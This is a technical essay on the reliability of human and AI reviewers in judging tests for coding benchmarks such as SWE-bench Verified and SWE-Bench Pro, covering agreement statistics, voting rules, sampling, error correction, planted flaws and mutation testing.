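Under a different rule, OpenAI could have kept many more tasks. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026), which uses the published labels to evaluate AI reviewers, includes enough counts to calculate how often the three human reviewers agreed about the tests. All three approved the tests of about 660 tasks, and all three rejected the tests of 321. They disagreed on the remaining 718, or 42% of the total. If OpenAI had removed a task only when all three reviewers objected to its tests, it would have removed 19% on those grounds instead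 of 61%. Majority voting would probably have removed a little under 40%.

Researchers often summarise such disagreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In *SPICE*, Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2025) calculated an alpha of 0.41 for these judgements of tests, below the usual minimum of about 0.67 for reliable labels.

The veto seems to have removed hard tasks more often than easy ones. Reviewers estimated that 22.2% of the 1,699 tasks, or about 377, would take an experienced engineer more than an hour. OpenAI kept as many of these as it could, but only 45 (about 12%) are in the final benchmark, compared with about 37% of the shorter tasks. Long tasks may really have more flaws, since their tests cover more behaviour, but they also give reviewers more to object to. A lab that wants hard training tasks should expect a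 veto to remove many of them.

### The flaws that three reviewers missed

In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (June 2025), Brand and Denain estimated that 5% to 10% of the approved tasks were still invalid. They read 40 of the tasks that none of five leading systems could solve and judged 14 invalid, by a standard they considered strict.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a larger audit, of 138 approved tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. The audit found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of these tasks, or about 82. Even if the other 362 tasks are all sound, that is 16% of the benchmark.

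Over-strict tests were the most common problem, at 35.5% of the audited tasks. In one task, the tests import `get_annotation`, a function the developers had introduced in their fix. That name isn't in the bug report, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails before the tests run. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour outside the task. For example, the developers of the mathematics library SymPy had fixed three bugs in one pull request, and their tests cover all three, but the task describes only one.

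Reviewers in 2024 had a fair chance of seeing such problems because OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* specifically warned them about function names, variable names and error messages that appear in the tests but not in the report. But reviewers also had to familiarise themselves with the original pull request before scoring anything. This may have weakened the warning, since reading the pull request first can make a name like `get_annotation` look like part of the task.

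Both reviews mostly missed low-coverage tests, which check too little. The 2026 audit began with tasks that a model kept failing, but low-coverage tests make a task easier to pass, so most of them would be among the 362 tasks that nobody audited. In 2024, reviewers had to judge whether all reasonable solutions would pass the tests, but not whether wrong solutions would fail. They could report a weak test only under "other major issues", at the end of the review form. "Verified" therefore meant mainly that a correct solution had a good chance of passing.

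### A hand inspection of model-written tests

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) showed the size of this gap more clearly by using GPT-5 to add stronger tests to the 500 approved tasks. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 changes written by 30 leading agents, all of which had passed the original tests. In 251 of the 500 tasks, at least one previously passing change failed.

In one task, agents must change how Django, a web framework, passes a database password to another program. The receiving function accepts only text. The developers' fix converts the password to text first, but their test uses a password that is already text. Twenty-five of the agents' changes left out the conversion and passed. None of the questions about unfair tests would have led a reviewer to this gap.

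Yu and colleagues also inspected the new tests, which a model had written, by hand. The model had already tried to remove any requirement specific to the developers' fix, but the inspection still found such requirements in 53 of the 500 tasks. The researchers revised or deleted them before calculating the results above. They describe this 10.6% as a rate of false rejects, but Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, point out that it is the share of tasks with a faulty added test, not the share of correct changes that the tests reject.

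The inspection also missed some over-strict tests. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) re-examines 60 Django changes that the strengthened tests had rejected and 30 that had passed them. AI agents rechecked each verdict against written rules, and the three researchers each checked a third of them. They overturned eight of the 60 rejections, seven because the test required a detail that the bug report didn't specify and one because the test was broken. They also decided that three of the 30 accepted changes were wrong. A model then checked the 55 changes that now counted as wrong and found that, for 32 of them, the bug report may not have required the tested behaviour. The 19.8% figure therefore probably overestimates the share of wrong solutions, although many of the gaps in the original tests are real.

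### Five reviewers on SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro contains longer tasks, and its makers tried to prevent over-strict tests by adding written requirements to each description. OpenAI recommended it as a replacement in February 2026 and withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports the audit that led to the withdrawal.

An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks based on their descriptions, their tests and some models' attempts. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two separate ways. In one, AI agents investigated each task several times and could explore the project, run the tests and study why attempts had failed. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. In the other, five experienced engineers reviewed each task after training on the benchmark's goals, the types of flaw and difficult cases.

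The engineers formed a judgement from the description, the tests and the reference solution before they could consult the filter's analysis or the record of a model's attempt. This order lets people find flaws that the software missed and makes them less likely to repeat its conclusions. OpenAI didn't try another order, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The engineers also saw only tasks that the filter had flagged, and anyone who knew this had a reason to expect a flaw. They had to support each label with concrete evidence, and cases of disagreement or low confidence went to a further review.

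| | Engineers | Agents and a researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 249 (34.1%) | 200 (27.4%) |
| Tasks with low coverage as the main flaw | 9.4% | 4.1% |

When the agents assigned a type of flaw, the engineers agreed in 74% of cases. The engineers chose several types for one task more often than the agents did. OpenAI concludes that the agents were conservative and missed overlapping problems. That is plausible, but nobody had an independent list of the true flaws, so the extra 49 tasks could also include false alarms.

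The difference in low coverage is about 69 tasks against 30, which suggests that engineers who read a test alongside its task notice missing checks when their training mentions them. Models' failed attempts do little to reveal this flaw, because they draw attention to what a test rejects. The true number of low-coverage tests is probably higher, since neither group examined the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

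### What extra reviewers add

None of these campaigns measured how often one reviewer catches a flaw, so they can't show what each additional reviewer contributed. A simple calculation can, using the 49% detection rate and 26% false alarm rate from the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues. Suppose a lab has 1,000 tests, 200 of them flawed, and reviewers make mistakes independently.

One reviewer would accept 102 flawed tests and 592 sound ones, so 14.7% of the accepted tests would be flawed. With three reviewers who can each reject a test, a flawed test survives only if all three miss the flaw, which has a 13% chance (0.51³). But a sound test also needs all three to approve it, which has a 41% chance (0.74³).

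| Rule | Flawed tests accepted (of 200) | Sound tests accepted (of 800) | Flawed share of accepted tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 102 | 592 | 14.7% |
| Three, reject if all object | 176 | 786 | 18.3% |
| Three, reject if most object | 103 | 666 | 13.4% |
| Three, reject if any objects | 27 | 324 | 7.6% |
| Five, reject if most object | 104 | 709 | 12.8% |
| Five, reject if any objects | 7 | 178 | 3.7% |

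Majority voting triples the work and catches no more flawed tests than one reviewer does. If each reviewer has a detection rate of *d*, at least two of three will object to a flawed test with probability

*d*²(3 − 2*d*)

This is higher than *d* only if *d* is above one half, because a majority vote makes the more likely verdict even more likely. Each reviewer is slightly more likely to approve a flawed test than to object to it, so the majority's detection rate falls from 49% to 48.5%, and would keep falling with more reviewers. For a sound test, the more likely verdict is the right one, and the acceptance rate rises from 74% to 83%. The small improvement from 14.7% to 13.4% comes entirely from keeping more sound tests.

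Letting any reviewer reject a test removes flaws, but a lab then needs about three candidate tests for every one it keeps. Stopping at the first objection lowers the average from three reviews per candidate to about 2.2. That still means more than six reviews for each accepted test, compared with 1.4 when one person decides. The extra work may be acceptable if a model can easily write new tests, especially in training, where a systematic false accept can do lasting damage. For a small benchmark of carefully built tasks, losing 59% of the sound ones would be hard to justify.

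The results also depend on how many tests are flawed to begin with. If half are, one in four accepted tests is still flawed after review by three people who each have a veto. OpenAI's 2024 campaign provides a rough check on the calculation. At the rates above, if about a third of tasks were flawed, three such reviewers would remove 68.3% of all tasks, and about 14% of the accepted ones would be flawed. The later audit found at least 16%. The agreement could be partly luck, because the rates come from single assertions about short functions, while the campaign judged whole tasks. But it suggests that the calculation isn't wildly wrong, and that it underestimates the share of accepted tasks that are flawed.

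### Flaws that everyone misses

The calculation is optimistic partly because reviewers don't make their mistakes independently. Some flaws are hard for almost everybody to spot, like the incorrect assertion for `common`. Asking three people about that assertion helps much less than the average detection rate implies.

Suppose that reviewers catch half of the flawed tests 82% of the time and the other half 16% of the time, so the average is still 49%. Three reviewers who can each veto a test would miss 1 of the 100 easier flaws and 59 of the 100 harder ones. That leaves 60 flawed tests, more than twice the 27 in the table. If false alarms remained independent, 15.6% of the accepted tests would be flawed, slightly worse than with one reviewer. False alarms probably cluster too, in which case reviewers would reject fewer sound tests and this percentage would be somewhat lower.

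The SWE-bench labels may show such a blind spot. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* reexamined the 660 or so tasks whose tests all three reviewers had approved and removed 148 (22%), mainly because the tests demanded an exact error message that the description didn't give. The instructions had warned reviewers about this flaw. If each reviewer independently caught 49% of such tests, all three would miss 13%, and about 1,100 of the 1,699 tasks would need to have had the flaw to leave 148 behind. It is much more likely that reviewers rarely treated exact messages as a serious problem.

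Some of the 148 may not be mistakes. In one example from the paper, the test expects the message `argument bar: invalid int value: 'twelve'`. Python's standard tool for reading command-line arguments produces that wording automatically, so most correct fixes would pass. Reviewers could also have noticed that a test required an exact message and given the test a score of 1, which the form defined as a test that may miss some unusual solutions.

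*Multi-SWE-bench* (2025) had much the same problem. It applied OpenAI's guidelines to 2,456 tasks in seven other languages, with two reviewers per task. A rereading then removed 384 tasks, about 23% of those whose tests both reviewers had approved. Agreement between reviewers with the same instructions is therefore weak evidence that a test is sound.

People often disagree even when they judge programs rather than tests. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which 35 professional developers assessed 189 program fixes, with five judgements for each. All five judgements agreed for only 118 of the fixes. The developers didn't maintain the projects, so even a unanimous judgement couldn't establish what the maintainers had wanted.

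A lab could give each reviewer a different job, since three people who answer the same general question are more likely to overlook the same thing. One could look only for wrong programs that would pass the test, another only for correct programs that would fail it, and a third could write a solution from the description without seeing the test. None of the campaigns divided the work this way, so this suggestion is an inference from the errors above.

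### Choosing and training reviewers

Better reviewers help more than additional ones. The selected crowd workers in the experiment by Pastore and colleagues had a detection rate of 86% and a false alarm rate of about 8% on tests of a stack. If one person with those rates reviewed the 1,000 tests above, 3.7% of the accepted tests would be flawed and 92% of the sound tests would survive. Five average reviewers who can each veto a test would also reach 3.7%, but they would keep only 22% of the sound tests. Majority voting helps when reviewers are as good as the selected workers. Three of them would reduce the flawed share to 1.3% and keep 98% of the sound tests. A lab shouldn't count on such rates for harder material, so it should measure its own reviewers before deciding how many to hire.

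Training alone may not be enough to make reviewers agree. Oliva and colleagues tried to repeat OpenAI's procedure on 840 tasks from SWE-Gym, a set of training tasks whose tests also come from developers. Their seven reviewers were software engineering researchers with at least three years of professional experience. The reviewers spent a week studying OpenAI's labels and discussing differences every day, then met at least weekly during the seven-week main review. Two people judged each task. Their weekly alpha for tests ranged from about 0 to 0.39, never reaching 0.67.

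Knowing the project seemed to matter more. Agreement about tests was highest in the first week, when many tasks came from a project the team had already discussed in depth. It was lowest when the reviewers reached SQLGlot, a tool for translating database queries, a subject they didn't know well. Reviewers needed up to two hours to get used to a new project and then 20 to 40 minutes per task. The work took about 882 hours in total, and all the reviewers reported burnout. Oliva and colleagues conclude that large manual reviews are impractical without people who contribute to the projects. They offer their own tool as an alternative to manual review, but the agreement figures support their conclusion. A lab could at least give each reviewer many tasks from the same project in a row.

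*Multi-SWE-bench* gave its 68 outside reviewers an hour of training and required their labels to reach 80% accuracy against reference answers. If a fifth of the tests are flawed, a reviewer can reach that accuracy by approving every test. A lab's entry exam should therefore set separate minimums for the share of flawed tests that a reviewer catches and the share of sound tests that they accept. The exam should also include every type of flaw the lab cares about, because an exam without low-coverage tests, for example, can't show whether a reviewer would spot them.

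A small number of examples also gives only a rough estimate of a reviewer's skill. A reviewer who catches 16 of 20 flawed tests has a measured detection rate of 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. OpenAI's 50 labelled tasks would be enough to screen out people who guess, but not to tell a good reviewer from a very good one. Mixing tests with known flaws into reviewers' ordinary work would improve the estimate over time and show whether they become less careful.

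### Rejecting a test only on evidence

A lab can require proof of each objection to a test, instead of counting votes or giving every reviewer a veto. Scale AI, which makes SWE-Bench Pro, took this approach when it revised the benchmark with Reflection. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that two audits, carried out mostly by AI agents, flagged 200 of the 731 tasks. Twenty-three engineers then examined every claim, each working in a programming language they used professionally. They recorded whether the claim held and cited the line of the test or description that proved it. The most serious claims got a second independent review and then a third by the project team.

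The engineers found no basis for the claims about 45 of the 200 tasks. Under a veto, the benchmark would have lost all 45. The engineers could also repair a task by adding a missing requirement to its description. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, then wrote a solution from the new description alone. The team accepted the repair only if this solution passed the hidden tests. This guards against tests that are too strict but can't reveal tests that check too little, because the solution would pass those anyway. The engineers generally didn't write new tests, so the team discarded 33 tasks whose tests checked too little or checked the wrong things.

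Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, set a similar standard of proof for tests that serve as rewards. They used two AI models to review 2,001 tasks from SWE-Gym. Either model could flag an assertion, but the flag counted only if one of them wrote a reasonable alternative fix that the tests rejected. By this standard, 55% of the tasks had a test that failed correct solutions. To check the flags, two of the researchers judged a sample without knowing the models' verdicts. For 33 of 45 flagged assertions, both agreed that the task left the tested detail open. Among 30 unflagged assertions, one researcher found three such cases and the other found one.

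Requiring proof takes expert time. In the SWE-Bench Pro revision, the engineers worked 404 hours, or about two hours per flagged task. If three average reviewers worked at the rates in the table, at least one would flag 649 of the 1,000 tests, and most of those tests would be sound. The experts would save only about a third of the effort of reviewing every test themselves. The method becomes efficient when the first reviewers raise few false alarms.

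It also can't catch a flaw that nobody reports. After the engineers had dealt with the flags, the SWE-Bench Pro team reread the whole set and, in 94 tasks, added something that the tests required but the description had left out. The earlier flags had led to only 25 such repairs.

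## Checking a sample and estimating how many flaws remain

The SWE-Bench Pro team could reread its whole benchmark because it had only 731 tasks. Generated collections can be a hundred or a thousand times larger, so their makers have people check a sample and use the result to estimate how many flaws the rest contain. The estimate will be wrong if the sample isn't representative of the collection or the reviewers misjudge the tests in it.

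### A sample of 600 tasks from 97,659

In a simple random sample, every task has the same chance of selection. The share of flawed tasks in the sample then differs from the share in the collection only by chance, with a standard error of

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where *p* is the share of flawed tasks and *n* is the number checked. The size of the collection doesn't appear in the formula, so a sample of 600 is about as precise for a million tasks as for a hundred thousand.

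To take a stratified sample, reviewers divide a collection into groups, called strata, and draw at random from each, so that small groups are sure to be included. *POSEIDON* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a stratified sample to audit a collection of 97,659 scientific data-analysis tasks. The model DeepSeek-V4-Flash had created the tasks from code in 7,110 public repositories. A reference program produced the expected answer to each task, and the pipeline generated a script to check for it. GPT-5.5 then reviewed the tasks and sent faulty ones back for up to three rounds of repair. Attempts that passed the scripts' checks became training examples for smaller models.

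The strata combined scientific field, type of task and difficulty. Larger strata contributed more tasks, but every combination of field and task type in the collection contributed at least 10. Three people with a PhD or similar research experience reviewed each task, and at least one of them knew the field. They saw the task, the data, the reference program and the checking script, but not GPT-5.5's verdict or its reasons. All three recorded their decisions before discussing any disagreement. In a separate run, the script also had to accept the reference answer and reject at least two wrong ones.

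Of the 600 tasks, 573 (95.5%) met every criterion. The other 27 failed at least one or could not be conclusively verified. If the 600 tasks are treated as a simple random sample, the estimated share of unsound tasks is 4.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 6.5%. That range corresponds to between 3,000 and 6,300 tasks in the full collection.

The paper doesn't report how often the three auditors agreed, and it describes the acceptance rule in two ways. According to the main text, all three had to approve a task, but according to the appendix, every criterion had to pass after discussion and, if necessary, a senior auditor's ruling. Under the second rule, a task that one auditor had rejected could still have been accepted after discussion. The choice of rule could matter a lot, since reviewers of SWE-bench disagreed about the tests in 42% of tasks. The audit also covered only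 tasks that GPT-5.5 had accepted, so it can't show how many sound tasks GPT-5.5 rejected.

The minimum of 10 tasks per stratum also complicates the estimate. Ten fields and four task types make up to 40 strata, so the minimum could account for as many as 400 of the 600 sampled tasks, and rare combinations probably make up more of the sample than of the collection. To correct for this, an analyst multiplies each stratum's flaw rate by its share of the collection and adds up the results. The published 95.5% is unweighted (573 of 600), so the weighted figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Ten tasks are also too few to give a precise flaw rate for a single stratum. Even if all 10 are sound, up to 26% of the stratum could be flawed.

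A sample can still help reviewers find the causes of flaws. *X-Coder* (2026) describes a collection of synthetic programming-contest tasks and reports a manual check of 150 random ones. The generated tests had correct expected outputs for 87.3% of those tasks. Most of the wrong outputs (94%) had the same cause. When a task asked for a function and didn't specify a standard input and output, the generated tests expected an empty output. A simple program can check every task for this pattern, and the team added a filter for it. Estimating how many flaws remain would then require a new sample, because the first one describes the collection before the filter was added.

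### Early checks of model-written questions

Spot checks of model-written evaluations date back at least to *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), by Perez and colleagues. One of its datasets has about 24,500 multiple-choice questions about traits such as a desire for power. People wrote roughly a third of them, and models wrote the rest, with crowd workers checking samples. The questions don't run code, but each has an answer key that identifies the choice showing the trait, much as an assertion specifies the correct result.

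A later critique, *Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking*, found that the answer keys for power-seeking and wealth-seeking were entirely inverted. Some questions appeared more than ten times, some entries had answers but no question, and a few answers contained hints such as "PICK THIS". Claude 3 Haiku chose the power-seeking answer on 25% of the human-written questions about power-seeking and 88% of the model-written ones. The critics suspected that this gap came partly from the early model that wrote the questions, although an inverted key could also produce it. They also found faults in the human-written questions, which an AI judge rated slightly lower on average than the model-written ones.

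Sampling is a poor way to find some faults, such as duplicate questions. Suppose a question appears 10 times among 1,000. A random sample of 50 has only about a 9% chance of including it at least twice, and a reviewer who sees it once has no reason to object. A program can find exact duplicates in the whole set within seconds. Sampling works well for an inverted answer key, which affects every question in a category, so one careful comparison with the definition would expose it.

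*Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (Chan, Riché and Clifton, 2023) compared contractors' reviews of AI-written scenarios with the researchers' own. The researchers had an early OpenAI model write 1,200 scenarios meant to match games from economics. Three paid contractors answered a list of yes-or-no questions about each scenario, and the majority answer counted. The researchers then answered the same questions for 20 scenarios per game. They disagreed with the majority on 28% of the scenarios for dividing a resource, 30% of those about punishment and 85% of those meant to be a prisoner's dilemma, even though they had given the contractors regular feedback. With only 20 scenarios, the true rate for the prisoner's dilemma could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 95%, but even 64% would mean that the contractors' verdicts on that game were unreliable.

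### Correcting for the reviewers' mistakes

If reviewers object to 14% of a sample, the true share of flawed tests is probably not 14%. Some objections are false alarms, and some flawed tests get through. Specificity is one minus the false alarm rate, so the share of tests that reviewers object to is

observed = true × detection + (1 − true) × (1 − specificity)

This has the same form as the earlier formula for a model's measured pass rate, with a reviewer in place of the test. Solving it for the true rate gives

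true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (detection + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to AI judges. For reviewers with a detection rate of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.95, the true rate is (0.14 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.6 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.09/0.55, which is 16.4%. In a sample of 1,000 tests, the numbers would be:

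| | Flawed | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer objects | 98 | 42 | 140 |
| Reviewer accepts | 66 | 794 | 860 |
| Total | 164 | 836 | 1,000 |

The corrected rate is close to the observed one because 66 missed flaws and 42 false alarms partly cancel out. But 30% of the objections are to sound tests, and reviewers accepted 40% of the flawed tests.

The correction also makes the estimate less certain, because dividing by 0.55 magnifies any error in the observed rate. For a sample of 300 tests, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way, even if the detection rate and specificity are known exactly. A lab has to estimate both from tests it already knows to be flawed or sound, and the interval that Lee and colleagues recommend includes this uncertainty. If the two rates come from 50 flawed and 50 sound tests, a simple version of their formula gives a margin of about 12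 points, so the true flaw rate could be anywhere from 4% to 29%. Most of the added uncertainty comes from the specificity. The large majority of tests are sound, so a small change in the false alarm rate greatly changes the number of objections. A lab that can label only 100 tests would do slightly better with about 70 sound and 30 flawed tests.

The method gives unreliable estimates when reviewers are poor. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. Readers in the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues caught 49% of incorrect assertions and rejected 26% of correct ones, so the denominator, which is the difference between these rates, is only 0.23. If 10% of the tests were flawed, such readers would object to about 28% of them. The formula would correct this to 10%, but with a margin of error of 22 percentage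 points for a sample of 300. Better reviewers would therefore improve the estimate far more than a somewhat larger sample.

The result can be negative. If those same readers objected to only 14% of a sample, the formula would give minus 52%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the correction to estimate how often reviews of scientific papers make similar points, sets negative results to zero. That is reasonable when chance puts a result slightly below zero. A result far below zero means the assumed false alarm rate doesn't apply to this sample, perhaps because it came from harder tests, and a lab should measure the rate again.

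The POSEIDON result needs the same correction, but nobody measured the auditors' error rates. If the auditors caught 60% of the unsound tasks and their discussions removed every false alarm, the true share of unsound tasks would be 7.5% instead of 4.5%. If they caught every unsound task, but a few of the 27 tasks they rejected were sound, the true share would be below 4.5%.

### When reviewers find nothing

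If reviewers check 300 random tests and find no flaws, a lab can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the collection is flawed, assuming the reviewers never miss a flaw. If a share *r* of the tests is flawed, the chance of finding none in the sample is (1 − *r*)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when *r* is about 1%.

If a fraction *r* of tests are flawed and reviewers catch only half of the flaws, they will report a flaw in any given test with probability *r*/2. The chance that they report none in a sample of 300 tests is then (1 − *r*/2)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when *r* is about 2%. A sample with no reported flaws therefore gives an upper bound on *r* of about 2%, at 95% confidence. In general, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the product of the number of tests and the detection rate, so reviewers who catch a fifth of the flaws would have to check 1,500 tests to establish the 1% bound that reviewers who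 catch every flaw get from 300.

If reviewers raise no objections and their false-alarm rate is zero, the correction formula doesn't help, because it gives a true rate of zero whatever the detection rate. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an AI judge of agents that handle transactions flagged nothing in one batch, so no adjustment of its reports could recover the true rate. If the detection rate is known, it is still possible to put a bound on the true rate, but only for the kinds of flaw that the reviewers can detect. If they never look for missing checks, a clean sample of any size could come from a collection full of low-coverage tests.

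Reviewers who object to nothing may have stopped reading carefully. If their false alarm rate is 5%, they should object to about 15 of 300 tests even if every test is sound.

### Planting flaws to measure detection

To measure its reviewers' detection rate, a lab can plant flaws in sound tests and mix these into the ordinary work. Take this test for the division task:

```
assert abs(ratio(7, 2) - 3.5) <= 0.001
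```

Planting flaws in some tests before review shows how well reviewers find them. For example, a test of division could be changed to check only 8 divided by 2, which would give it low coverage, or to allow no error, which would make it over-strict. The share of planted flaws that reviewers report estimates their detection rate, and their objections to unaltered tests give their false alarm rate.

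*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) used planted flaws in a related task, testing whether AI models can judge the design of machine-learning experiments. A model added one flaw to each description of an experiment from a published paper, typically changing only 2% of the text. This produced 1,858 pairs of original and flawed designs, and the AI reviewers had to choose the sounder design in each. Because the two versions are otherwise the same, differences in topic, length or writing can't explain a reviewer's choice. Claude Opus 5 chose correctly in both orders of presentation for 77.9% of the pairs, compared with 25% for random guessing.

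A flaw is easier to find when a reviewer sees both versions together, because they can look for the difference. All the models were less accurate, by 4 to 19 percentage points, when they scored each design by itself. Telling models that one design contained a flaw also helped both of the models tested this way. To estimate how often people catch flaws in ordinary work, a lab should therefore show each reviewer only one version of a test and not reveal which tests it has altered. Another reviewer can judge the other version, so the lab keeps the advantage of matched material.

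Planted flaws need checking too, because a reviewer who misses one may be right that nothing is wrong. Ebadian and colleagues asked people with graduate-level training in machine learning whether the flaws were real, and 166 of 210 were. The sample overrepresented items that strong models had got wrong, so the researchers weighted the results to match the full benchmark and estimated that 86% of its items were valid. Among items that the three strongest models all missed, 66% were valid, compared with 93% among those that at least two of them solved.

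Planting harmless flaws by mistake inflates the final estimate. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of real flaws and object to 5% of sound tests, but 14% of the planted flaws are harmless. They would then report only about 52% of the plants. If the lab uses that figure as the detection rate, the earlier sample, in which reviewers objected to 14% of tests, would give an estimate of 19% flawed instead of 16.4%. The lab can prevent much of this error by confirming that each altered test passes a wrong program or fails a correct one.

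The measured detection rate also depends on the mix of planted flaws. If reviewers catch 80% of over-strict tests and 30% of low-coverage ones, planting equal numbers of each gives a measured rate of 55%. But if 90% of the real flaws are low-coverage tests and the rest are over-strict, the true rate is 35%. Measuring a separate rate for each type would avoid this error, although real flaws may still be harder to spot than planted ones of the same type.

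### Why flagged and disputed items give a biased estimate

Reviewers often start with the tests that look most suspicious, such as those on tasks that a model never solves. This finds flaws quickly but gives a poor estimate of how many there are. In the SWE-Gym study, Zhang and colleagues examined a training set of 512 tasks with human-written tests. A small model failed all eight attempts at 77 of them, and 57 of those (74%) had a test that rejected correct fixes. Applying that share to the whole set would give about 379 flawed tasks, but the audit identified 142. The other 85 were tasks that the model solved in some attempts but not others, so a reviewer who checked only the tasks it never solved would have missed them.

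Those 85 were also more harmful. They supplied 19.5% of the groups of attempts the model could learn from, while the 57 tasks it never solved supplied 0.9%. Replacing the never-solved tasks brought no average improvement across two benchmarks, but training on audited tasks raised the scores by 2.4 and 2.7 points.

An estimate for a whole collection therefore also needs a random sample of the unflagged tests, which OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro lacked. Suppose a filter flags 200 of 1,000 tests, and reviewers find flaws in 60 of 100 flagged tests and 5 of 100 unflagged ones. The estimated total is 200 × 0.60 + 800 × 0.05, or 160 flawed tests, a quarter of which the filter missed. In the SWE-Gym study, a further check of 79 randomly chosen tasks that the audit had cleared found 2 (2.5%) with tests that rejected correct fixes, although the true share could be as high as about 9%.

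Rechecking only disputed tests can also make a reviewer look more accurate than they are. Suppose a reviewer's verdicts match the existing labels on 80 of 100 tests. Someone rechecks the other 20 and decides that the reviewer was right about 10 of them, so the reviewer's measured accuracy rises from 80% to 90%. But if the reviewer and the label are both wrong on 10 of the 80 tests where they agree, the real accuracy is still 80%. Rechecking only the disagreements can't reveal these shared errors, and every label it changes counts in the reviewer's favour.

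Statisticians call rechecking only the disagreements discrepant analysis. Shen and colleagues avoided it by rechecking every label. They set the rules for this before rescoring the AI reviewers in their study, and they changed labels in both directions. A lab with thousands of labels could recheck every disagreement and a random sample of the agreements, then weight the two groups by their size.

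## Running a test against right and wrong programs

A computer can run every test in a collection, including those that reviewers don't sample. Running a test on programs already known to be right or wrong directly reveals its false rejects and false accepts. Most readers accepted the incorrect assertion for `common`, but one run on the lists `[1, 1, 2]` and `[1, 4]` would have exposed it.

### Checking the closeness assertion

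The simplest check is to run the test on the reference solution, which must pass. If it fails, either the test or the reference is wrong. A second check is to run the test on a dummy program that does nothing or always gives the same answer, which must fail. For a bug fix, the code from before the fix replaces the dummy.

The table shows the results of applying the faulty assertion for `has_close_elements` to three programs. The assertion accepts any result of False and ignores pairs of equal numbers. Bold marks a wrong verdict on the program's output for that input.

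| List and threshold | Right answer | Correct program | Always False | Always True |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `[1.0, 1.0]`, 0.5 | True | **fails** | **passes** | **fails** |
| `[1.0, 2.0, 3.0]`, 0.5 | False | passes | passes | fails |
| `[1.0, 1.3]`, 0.5 | True | passes | **passes** | passes |

The correct program fails only on the first input, so the reference check exposes the false reject only if someone includes that input.

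The program that always returns False passes on all three inputs, so the dummy check exposes the false accept. But someone who tried only the program that always returns True would see it fail on the second input and might conclude that the test was sound. When a function can return only two values, trying a dummy for each takes almost no effort.

### Mutation score

Mutants are harder to reject than dummies because they behave correctly on many inputs. The usual measure of how well a test detects them is

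mutation score = mutants caught / mutants that really behave differently from the original

Take this correct program:

```
def has_close_elements(numbers, threshold):
    for i in range(len(numbers)):
        for j in range(i + 1, len(numbers)):
            if abs(numbers[i] - numbers[j]) < threshold:
                return True
    return False
```

The next table lists five mutants and the results on the two inputs without repeated numbers. The repaired assertion compares `ret` with the right answer for every pair of positions.

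| Change to the program | Faulty assertion | Repaired assertion |
|---|---|---|
| `<` becomes `>` | caught | caught |
| `return True` becomes `return False` | missed | caught |
| the last `return False` becomes `return True` | caught | caught |
| `<` becomes `<=` | missed | missed |
| `numbers[i] - numbers[j]` becomes `numbers[j] - numbers[i]` | no difference | no difference |

The last mutant is equivalent to the original because a distance is the same in either direction. No input can tell them apart, so the mutant is left out of the score. The faulty assertion scores 2/4, or 50%, and the repaired one scores 3/4, or 75%.

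The missed mutants are more useful to a reviewer than the score. The mutant with `<=` gives a wrong answer only when two numbers are exactly the threshold apart. Adding the list `[1.0, 1.5]` with a threshold of 0.5 catches it and raises the repaired assertion's score to 100%.

A test can score high on catching mutants and still reject correct programs. For example, `assert ratio(1, 3) == 0.3333333333333333` catches every mutant that changes even the last digit of that result. To show that this assertion is too strict, someone has to run it against a different correct program, such as a version of `ratio` that rounds to four decimal places.

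Meta's *LLMs Are the Key to Mutation Testing and Better Compliance* (2025) recommends using mutants to find weak assertions, but notes that mutation testing has been hard to deploy despite more than five decades of research. Traditional tools make too many mutants to run on a large codebase, and many of the mutants don't resemble real mistakes.

### ProgramBench

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2026) applied the reference and dummy checks to a benchmark for which a model wrote most of the tests. A solver gets a compiled program that it can run but not read, along with the documentation, and must write source code that behaves the same way. The 200 programs range from small command-line tools to the media converter FFmpeg. For each one, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 explored the original program and its source code, then turned the behaviour it observed into tests. It wrote about 80%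 of the 248,853 tests from scratch and took the rest from the projects' own test suites.

A linter, which searches code for suspicious patterns without running it, flagged weak assertions. Its rules covered tests that check only whether the program exited normally, assertions of the form "A or B", and searches for text shorter than 15 characters. The agent had to revise these tests and any that the original program failed. At the end, the pipeline deleted every test that the original didn't pass consistently and every test that a dummy passed.

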